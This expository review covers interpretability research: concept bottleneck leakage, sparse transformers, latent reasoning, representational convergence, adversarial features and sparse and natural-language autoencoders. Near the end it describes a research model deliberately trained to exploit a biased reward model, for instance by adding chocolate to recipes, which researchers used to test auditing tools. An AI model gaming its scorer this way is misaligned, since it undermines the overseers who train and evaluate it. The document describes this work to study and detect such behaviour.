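Rudin doesn't claim that small readable models can match neural networks on photographs, where the labels contain little noise. The closest thing to a readable competitor for images is the concept bottleneck model, which makes its predictions from named concepts alone.

The effect of readable concepts on accuracy varies a good deal with the task. In Koh and colleagues' original experiments, an ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% when its two parts were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of about 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. This fits with how radiologists grade arthritis, since they look for the same signs that the models use as concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues, who had a language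 model write the concepts, reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network they started from.

Both bird models used the same 112 attributes, but training the parts together cut the error by about four points. That gap is suspicious because joint training can cause what researchers call leakage. Errors in the final answer change the concept scores, so a score can end up carrying information beyond the concept it is named after.

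Suppose a model grades knee x-rays as mild or severe using only one concept, bone spurs, which it scores from 0 to 1. The designer forgot to include joint narrowing. Of 100 x-rays that show no spurs, 60 are mild cases and 40 are severe because the joint has narrowed. If the score reports only spurs, it is 0 for all 100. The model then does best by calling them all mild, which gets 60 right.

Training can get around this by setting the score to 0.1 for x-rays with a normal joint and 0.3 for those with a narrowed one. The second part of the model can then learn to call any case above 0.2 severe, which makes all 100 answers right. The concept scores still look perfect if any score below 0.5 counts as "no spurs", but the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 reflects joint narrowing, not spurs.

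A radiologist who trusts the label will see a score of 0.3, note correctly that there are no spurs, and change the score to 0. The model's answer then changes from severe, which was right, to mild, which is wrong. The model got the forty extra answers right because the score labeled as spurs had come to mean something else.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, and accuracy would fall back to 60%. Debot and Marra do this in their experiments and also prevent errors in the final answer from changing the concept scores. But rounding protects less well when there are many concepts. With 112 yes-or-no attributes, a network could still pass on hidden information through unusual combinations of answers.

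A side channel lets the extra information through openly, as unnamed numbers, and accuracy often returns to that of an ordinary network. Debot and Marra wanted to know how much such models depend on the unnamed part. They ran each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel's contents replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image. The share of cases in which the two answers agree is their sidechannel independence score. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. (They give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but the formula they cite gives about 56% to 64%.)

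Their test can show how much readability a model loses when it regains accuracy through a side channel. Suppose a model gets 80% of cases right from its concepts alone and 84% with the side channel switched on. The side channel must have changed at least 4% of the answers. It may have changed many more, since any right answers it turned wrong would offset some of the wrong answers it corrected. In all of these cases, someone who reads only the concepts will miss what decided the answer. A table of accuracy results shows the four-point gain but not this loss of readability.

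When Debot and Marra trained side-channel models for accuracy alone, the models relied heavily on the unnamed part, even on a task where the named concepts contained everything necessary. They then added a penalty for each disagreement between the two modes:

training loss = error in the answer + α × error in the concepts + β × disagreement between the modes

A larger β pushes the model to rely on its concepts. On a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%, for a model that combines concepts and side channel in a weighted sum. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting whether someone is young belonged to unnamed numbers, but with it the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

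The penalty reduces the use of the side channel without removing it, so the difference of 0.19 points does not measure how much accuracy would be lost with full readability. The independence score can also be misleadingly high when one answer is very common. If both modes output "no" 95% of the time, they will agree in at least 90% of cases, regardless of what determines the other answers.

The same penalty sharply reduced accuracy in some models on another task, adding two handwritten digits. The concepts say which digits are in the images, so they determine the sum. But a weighted sum of yes-or-no concepts can't pick out the right total, for much the same reason that it can't handle "exactly one of two". Models that used a weighted sum either relied on the side channel to be accurate or were readable but inaccurate. Models that used a neural network instead could be accurate using the concepts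 alone, but people couldn't follow the rule. One rule-based model came close to perfect on both accuracy and readability after Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree.

A fair comparison on images would measure accuracy at several fixed levels of independence, with rounded concept scores, and would have experts correct some of the concepts. If accuracy does not drop much as the independence score approaches 100% and the corrections help, a model can use readable concepts for that task with little loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls, either the list of concepts is incomplete or the rule is too simple, and supplying the true value of every concept would help show which.

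### Language models

Language has no fixed list of concepts like the 112 bird attributes, because a model that writes about anything may need any concept. OpenAI researchers therefore tried to make the connections inside a language model easier to follow without choosing the concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained models in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so each activation depends on only a few others.

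To test whether this helped, they took simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly in computer code, and removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. They call what is left a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the task collapsed when the researchers disabled only those few parts.

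*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger share than in the ordinary small language model used for comparison.

The OpenAI researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same abilities. At that rate, a developer with a fixed computing budget would get a far weaker model by making it sparse, so comparing models of equal ability hides most of the disadvantage. The circuits also explain only simple behaviours in small models, and the circuit behind an argument or a long program may be too large to read.

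Other researchers have built named concepts into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), reports accuracy close to that of ordinary models at classifying texts, for instance by whether a review is positive. Like the bird task, this has a short list of possible answers. Writing text is harder, and their model for it also includes a part that isn't tied to named concepts.

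Steerling-8B, released by the start-up Guide Labs in early 2026, applies the idea to a model with eight billion parameters. It has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 more that were discovered in training, and a remainder that belongs to neither group. The company says the model performs in the same range as models trained on several times as much text. This is encouraging, but the discovered concepts and the remainder can act as a side channel, so the overall performance doesn't show how much the named concepts can do alone. Debot and Marra's test would help here too, by switching off everything without a name and measuring how much worse the model gets at ordinary tasks.

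Training sparse and ordinary models at several sizes would show whether the extra compute that sparse models need, now a factor of 100 to 1,000, changes with size. If the factor shrank steadily as models grew, readable circuits might become practical for large models. If it stayed constant or grew, they would probably remain a tool for studying small models.

### Reasoning in words or in vectors

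People can read a language model's written reasoning even when they can't read its activations. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured what it cost to keep this text readable in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its earlier model, R1-Zero, had learned to reason by trial and error from rewards for correct answers, and it often mixed languages within one piece of reasoning. For R1, the company added a second reward:

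language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The reward for reasoning in the question's language is 0.9 if the question is in English and 450 of the 500 words of reasoning are too. Training adds this to the reward for a correct answer, so a model that reasons in one language gets a slightly higher total reward than one that reasons equally well but mixes languages.

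DeepSeek reported that rewarding its model for reasoning in one language made performance slightly worse, but kept the reward because people prefer the result. In a later test on a smaller model, math scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell a little. The gain in readability is also modest, because the reward only counts words in the chosen language, and a passage in perfect English can leave out whatever determined the answer.

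Giving up words might save more, as Silver and Sutton expect. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A language model normally turns its last activations into a word and reads that word back as its next input. Their method, Coconut, skips the word and feeds the activations back in, so each step of reasoning is a list of numbers.

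They tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

| Task | Reasoning in words | Reasoning in vectors |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 77.5% | 97.0% |

On the mathematics problems, reasoning in vectors was less accurate than reasoning in words, but it took about a third as many steps and was much more accurate than answering immediately, which scored 16.5%. On the planning puzzles, vectors were much more accurate than words. According to the researchers, this is because writing a word commits the model to one path, whereas a vector can keep several possible next steps open.

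Learning the vectors still relied heavily on human language. Hao and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning in words and then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. Without this gradual replacement, the model did no better on the mathematics problems than one that answered immediately. A later method, CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025), also learns its vectors from written reasoning. On the same mathematics problems, it roughly matched reasoning in words with GPT-2 but did worse with a larger model of about a billion parameters.

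These experiments suggest that requiring readable reasoning reduces accuracy most on tasks where a model has to explore many possibilities at once, but they don't show a large loss in general. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might explore those possibilities well enough in words. A better test would train two large models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one reasoning in words and the other in vectors, and compare them on mathematics, programming and planning. Researchers could also vary the strength of DeepSeek's language reward to see whether the small loss in accuracy stays small when training pushes harder for readable text.

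## How far learned concepts differ from human ones

How much accuracy a network loses when restricted to readable concepts depends partly on what networks learn without that restriction. The loss is small if they mostly learn concepts people already have, but otherwise even a long list of named concepts will miss much of what makes a network accurate. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently at many levels of abstraction. Other researchers expect the differences to shrink.

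### Two expectations

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in blog posts in 2020 and 2021. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture nearly everything about them that matters at a distance, for example to a piston or a thermometer. Noise wipes out the other details. Wentworth expects most of the physical world to have short summaries like these, and he expects people and AI systems to arrive at roughly the same ones because they have to predict the same world. A network would then learn something like "tree" for the same reason people did. But which summary is useful depends on what the learner has to predict, so the hypothesis has less clear implications for a network that only has to choose chess moves.

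In a related prediction about networks, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that those trained on photographs and those trained on sentences will converge on a shared statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the paper treats photographs and sentences as similar shadows of one world. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They limit the claim to systems that have to do many things well, since a narrow system may do better with shortcuts. They also concede that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could itself make networks more alike.

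*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted by Evan Hubinger as evhub (2019), reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected learned concepts to agree with human ones at first and diverge later. Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's view. On this account, very simple models, such as weighted sums, are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Concepts become clearer as models improve further, until the models reach roughly human ability. Beyond that point, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

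*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives little evidence that better image networks have clearer concepts. It relies mainly on Olah's experience and gives one example, InceptionV1 compared with the older AlexNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and asked which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. None of the nine networks they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. So the improvement Olah noticed seems to have stopped well before human-level ability, at least for single units. Concepts spread over many units may still have become clearer.

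Olah and Huh could both be right. Networks might become more and more like one another while moving away from people.

### How to measure agreement between networks

Researchers can't compare two networks activation by activation, because one may have 768 activations in a layer and the other 4,096, and the fifth activation in one has no counterpart in the other. They instead compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network. To compare an image network with a language model, they give pictures to the first and the pictures' captions to the second.

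Huh and colleagues use a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, they find the *k* other items with the most similar activations in each network, and count how many appear in both lists:

score = average over all items of (neighbours in both lists ÷ *k*)

With *k* = 2, the score for a picture of a robin compares its two nearest neighbours in each model. If these are pictures of a sparrow and a crow in the image network, and captions describing a sparrow and a worm in the language model, the lists share one of two neighbours and the robin scores 0.5.

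Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks in this way and found that those that did well on a range of tasks were more alike. They then compared image networks with language models that had never been trained on pictures, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks.

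The highest score was about 0.16, so on average the networks shared about 1.6 of ten neighbours. Random lists would share about 0.1 of ten (10 × 10 ÷ 1,023), so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

They also prove that, in an idealised world, networks would converge exactly. Some networks learn by judging whether two things belong together, and the ideal similarity for such a network is

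log (how often *a* occurs when *b* does ÷ how often *a* occurs overall),

up to a constant. If snow appears in 10% of scenes but in half of those with skis, the similarity of "snow" and "skis" is log (0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.6. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from captions would both arrive at 1.6, provided that the photographs and captions each record everything in the scene. Real captions don't. Huh and colleagues' own counterexamples are that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their tests, more detailed captions did bring the two kinds of network closer together.

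Models and people can form similar concepts of colour without sharing senses. Language models trained only on text learn which colour words occur in similar contexts, and the resulting distances between colours closely match how similar the colours look to people. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same distances by counting how often colours occur near each other in photographs.

### Tests of convergence in 2026

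Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large networks can look alike by chance. With 1,024 items and thousands of activations per item, some similarity measures give clearly positive scores even for unrelated numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, so the best match can score high by chance.

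To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times. Only the part of a score above the level that shuffled data rarely exceed then counts:

corrected score = (score − shuffled level) ÷ (1 − shuffled level)

A raw score of 0.30 with a shuffled level of 0.25 becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.07.

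Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. One of their measures, CKA, takes into account the similarities between all items, not only those between near neighbours. After the correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart items are.

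Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is very deep. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on a car's nearest neighbour only because there is just one other car. They enlarged the collection to 15 million, which gave each network much closer matches to choose from. The agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. In a large collection, both networks can choose sensibly and still disagree, because an image network may pick a car photographed from the same angle while a language model picks a caption that names the same model of car.

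The fall in agreement between image networks and language models partly reflects a change in what the score measures. The ten nearest of 15 million pictures are far more alike than the ten nearest of 1,024, so the larger collection tests finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement stayed about the same at every size. But two image networks, or two language models, still agreed fairly well on close neighbours in the large collections. This shows that networks can agree on fine distinctions, although image networks and language models mostly don't agree with each other on them.

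Short captions don't fully explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues lengthened the captions for another set of photographs to several paragraphs, but agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. When they ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity, image networks and language models agreed only 51–58% as well as different image networks agreed with each other. The earlier trend of agreement rising with ability did not continue among language models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge than the strongest model in Huh and colleagues' study. It partly continued when ability was measured by tests closer to plain text prediction.

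Two papers from this autumn disagree about whether models converge on anything beyond which items are close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) join all the items into one network of links with the shortest possible total length. They find that image networks and language models increasingly link the same pairs of items, but that the lengths of the links match much less. They take this as evidence that the overall structure converges too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1.

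Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' correction. In one family of language models, it turned an upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). They attribute the reversal to correcting the best score over all layers. At a fixed middle or last layer, the corrected scores trended in the same direction as the original ones. They conclude that it is still unsettled whether networks converge in their overall structure.

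*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to. Given Koepke and colleagues' results, "overwhelming" seems right only for broad categories, such as cars versus dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar scores don't show that networks represent the same things, since some of the agreement may come from chance or spurious correlations. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling controls for chance but not for spurious correlations that occur in both pictures and captions.

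Two networks could get a perfect score by agreeing on every item's nearest neighbours, even if neither had a readable activation. This is because rotating all of a network's activations in the same way changes the individual activations but not the distances between items. To find out whether the networks' concepts are like ours, researchers have to compare them with people's.

### Comparisons with people

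Psychologists compare what people and networks find similar by showing three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used 4.7 million such choices that people had made about 1,854 objects. It compared them with the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each set of three pictures, a program used activations near the network's output to find the two most similar, and counted the third as the network's odd one out.

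They then looked for a short list of properties that would explain the choices. Each object gets a score of zero or more on each property, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. For example, with invented scores for "food" and "round", an apple might be (2, 1), a loaf of bread (2, 0) and a ball (0, 2). The apple and the bread have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, the apple and the ball 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, and the bread and the ball 0. The apple and the bread are the most similar pair, so the ball is the odd one out. If a network doubles the scores for roundness, the apple becomes (2, 2) and the ball (0, 4). Their similarity rises to 8, so the bread is now the odd one out. Both choices depend on properties people can name, but the network gives more weight to appearance.

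Mahner and colleagues needed 68 properties for people and 70 for an image network. Two raters judged only 5 of the 68 and 6 of the 70 to be unclear. However, most of the human properties were about what an object is or what it is for, while many of the network's were about how it looks, or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Four other image networks had the same bias towards appearance. In a direct comparison, the network's properties only approximated the human ones and applied less consistently, so their names fitted less well than they had first seemed to.

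"More than nine in ten" refers to the 70 properties, not to VGG-16 as a whole. Mahner and colleagues required the properties to be few and never negative, partly to make them easier to interpret. The properties account for 84% of the variation in the network's similarities, and nobody named what accounts for the rest. All 1,854 objects also have ordinary names, so a concept that groups things in a way no language does would have had little chance to show up.

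In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues (2025) asked two AI systems similar questions. According to a summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the systems were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process pictures. Du and colleagues found 66 properties for each system and for people. The systems' properties, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret and closely matched people's. Both systems are now several generations old.

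Models that learn only from text differ from people mainly where the senses matter. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings were close to people's on properties such as emotion, but less close on what things feel like or how people move to use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's additional training on images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well a language model's concepts predicted the odd-one-out choices people had made about pictures. People agree with one another on about 68% of these choices, which is the most any model could be expected to achieve. The language model scored lower and differed from people on visual properties.

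Text-only models lack some of what people know from seeing and touching, and image classifiers rely too much on appearance. Both differences are consistent with what the networks were trained on. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the training data and task had a large effect on how well image networks match people's odd-one-out choices, while network size had almost none. Changing the training data or task is therefore more likely to make a network more human-like than making it bigger.

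### What it means to say that a network has learned "airplane"

People name a network's properties by looking at examples and saying what the examples have in common. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that this always involves interpretation. In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise places and found a unit that responded to aeroplanes, although nobody had taught the network about them. They concluded that it had learned the concept "airplane" in order to recognise hangars and airfields. They knew only that the unit responded to certain parts of certain pictures, and Räz writes that a network may "see a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane".

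The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty about people. If a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit parts" or "rabbit stage", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which. The researchers' method makes this difficulty worse for networks because it matches each unit against a fixed list of concepts. If the right description was "shiny tube" and the list didn't contain it, the program would return the best match on the list, which might be "airplane".

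More examples can narrow the choice between the two descriptions above if someone picks them to tell the two apart. A drawing of a shiny striped tube without wings would do this, as would one of a matt aeroplane without windows. Räz recommends using such artificial pictures and combining several methods, but thinks this would only partly solve the problem. His argument doesn't show that the network's concept differs from ours. People also learn "airplane" from a limited number of examples, so Quine's doubt applies to them too. But people usually agree with each other about new cases, whereas someone has to check whether a network agrees with them.

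### A network that adds by rotating

The problem is much smaller when researchers can describe a network's method mathematically and test the description on every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised these and got the others wrong, but after much more training it solved nearly all the sums. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method it was using to solve them.

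The network turns each number into an angle. On a clock with seven hours, each hour is a turn of 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, the network in effect turns by 5 hours and then by another 4, which brings it to 9 hours, the same place as 2. It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*

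To choose an answer *c*, it turns back by *c* hours and takes the cosine of the angle that is left:

score of *c* = cos(2π × (5 + 4 − *c*) ÷ 7)

For *c* = 2, seven hours are left, which is a full circle, so the score is cos(2π) = 1. For *c* = 3, six hours are left, and the score is cos(12π ÷ 7), or about 0.62.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

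The right answer scores highest, but on a clock with 113 hours its neighbours would score cos(2π ÷ 113), or 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. On the seven-hour clock, adding a hand that moves twice as fast gives 1 for the answer 2 and −0.22 for the answer 3. The totals are then 2 and 0.40, which widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60. The network in the study relied on five speeds. It failed when Nanda and colleagues removed these from its calculations, and did slightly better than before when they removed everything else.

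This way of adding was unfamiliar, and a person looking at the raw activations would have seen only numbers, but people already had every concept they needed to describe the method. The identity is centuries old, and mathematicians routinely break signals down into rotations at different speeds. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero may be similar, since they often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

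Addition is a favourable case for people trying to understand a network, because it has an exact mathematical structure that the researchers knew in advance. No comparable theory exists for recognising a dog. Even for addition, networks don't always learn the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to the network's design can make it learn a different procedure, although it still places the numbers on circles. Understanding one network may therefore not be enough to understand another that gives the same answers. This doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, who expect convergence only from networks that do many tasks.

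### Patterns people don't notice

Image networks learn some patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs from a collection with ten classes and slightly changed the pixels of each one until a trained network assigned it to a different class. For example, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog to people, but the network classified it as a frog. They then labelled each changed photograph with the class the network had assigned, so nearly all the labels in the new collection looked wrong to people.

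They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels. Guessing would get 10% right.

| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

The last result is the most telling because a network that learned from what people can see would get almost every photograph wrong. If every altered dog were labeled "frog", for example, it would classify a real dog as a frog. This network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. Those changes had to resemble something in ordinary photographs of frogs, or they wouldn't have helped with the test.

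Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. Networks use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy. Networks of different designs also seem to learn many of the same patterns, since a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. Because networks can converge on patterns that people don't share, agreement between them doesn't show that their concepts are human.

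Other researchers soon showed that the explanation does not cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed altered pictures that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful about ordinary photographs, so these alterations are only bugs in the network they were made for. Gabriel Goh (2019) found that when the new class was chosen at random, some information from visible features leaked into the training pictures, which makes the 63.3% result harder to interpret. He found no such leak when the old class determined the new one.

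In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these patterns are real features of the world that people can't detect or artefacts of the way a network processes pictures. Researchers can't distinguish the two by accuracy, because artefacts can be useful too. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, isn't an object in the scene, but it shows roughly where the sun was. Scientists might learn something about the world by studying the patterns if they are real features, but would mostly learn about the network if they are artefacts. They could still use an artefact once they knew what caused it.

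*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hidden patterns help networks that learn in different ways. The patterns were useful to networks that learn from labelled pictures, but of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. Features that people can see were useful to both kinds of network. Li and colleagues therefore regard the hidden patterns as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This counts against treating them as knowledge that people lack, though a pattern that helps with only one kind of training could still be present in the pictures.

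People may also be somewhat sensitive to such patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two slightly altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People were somewhat more likely than chance to choose the version altered to make networks classify it as a cat, even when the changes were very small. The effect was far weaker than in networks, but it suggests that at least some of these patterns affect human vision even though no one can say what they are.

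## How much of a learned representation can be put into words

The properties that Mahner and colleagues found in an image network left 16% of the variation in its similarities unexplained. Tools that describe a language model's activations in words also leave part unexplained, often a larger part. The unexplained part might consist of concepts people have no words for, or the tools might just be crude.

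The three tools below start from a language model's activations at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). In a large model, these activations are a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns the list into a small set of labelled features, a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few paragraphs of English, and the Jacobian lens turns it into a ranking of tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

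A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations *x* as a sum of directions from a long catalogue, which may contain millions of them:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d* is called a feature, its strength *f* is zero or more, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that calculates the strengths so as to minimise the average of

(squared difference between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (sum of the strengths).

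The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second keeps most feature strengths at zero, because a sum of a million features would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

The second term also usually makes the copy imperfect. Take the toy chess network's activations, (0.6, 0, 1.5, 0.2), and suppose the catalogue contains the features (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). With strengths of 1.5 and 0.6, they add up to (0.48, 0, 1.5, 0.36), which has a squared error of 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.09. Suppose the catalogue also has separate features for the first and fourth numbers. Using those instead of the combined feature would give a perfect copy, but the strengths would add up to 2.3 and the loss would be 1.15. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the imperfect copy.

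The features come without names. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives several examples. One feature responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and its label describes numeric constraints and ranges. Another responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. English has no word for that, but a short phrase describes it clearly.

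A label of this kind is a guess based on the strongest examples, so it has the same weakness as the label on the "airplane" unit that Räz discusses. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a feature may combine things that should be separate.

The best-known autoencoders recovered much of the variation in a model's activations but also missed much of it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features, and recovered at least 65% of the variance. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a weighted sum of the original activations predicted about half of an autoencoder's error and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. The errors are therefore far from random. The passages that larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly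 were also mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders did.

The half that a weighted sum couldn't predict contained fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn, so some of that half probably comes from the autoencoder and not from the model. Missing concepts are more likely to be in the predictable half, though they could turn out to be ordinary ones.

Researchers also disagree about what the features are good for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state their view in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who wants to detect flattery can fit a concept vector to labelled answers. An autoencoder trained without those labels may spread flattery over several features or lose part of it in its reconstruction error, which helps explain why simpler methods often do better at such tasks. But someone who doesn't know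 what to look for can't label examples of it, and a catalogue of features at least provides candidates.

This distinction explains many of the disappointing results, but discovery has limits too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed errors in the model that scores answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring model favoured chocolate. AI agents had to work out the underlying cause of its odd behaviour. An autoencoder trained on general text gave them a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a biased scorer, and it did not reliably help them succeed. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data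 included documents about those biases. An autoencoder can apparently miss the most important concept in a model if that concept is rare in the autoencoder's training data.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, built a tool that writes its descriptions itself. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to produce the original activations. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

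loss = average of (squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction from *z*).

The researchers report the result as a share of the variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activations)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor reduces the error to 0.3, the share is 0.7. For the Claude models in the study, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8.

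Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on plain-prose summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading passages, describing what a language model might be thinking about at the point where each passage stopped. After this stage the share recovered was 0.3 to 0.4. The main training, which included a penalty to keep the text readable, then raised it.

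The researchers also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. The quality of the writing still fell steadily during training.

Even so, a share of 0.7 doesn't mean that people can read 70% of what the model represents. A description can help the reconstructor by quoting the passage the model was just given, since the same passage would produce the same activations, and descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences. A person who reads such a quotation learns what went into the model but not how the model processed it.

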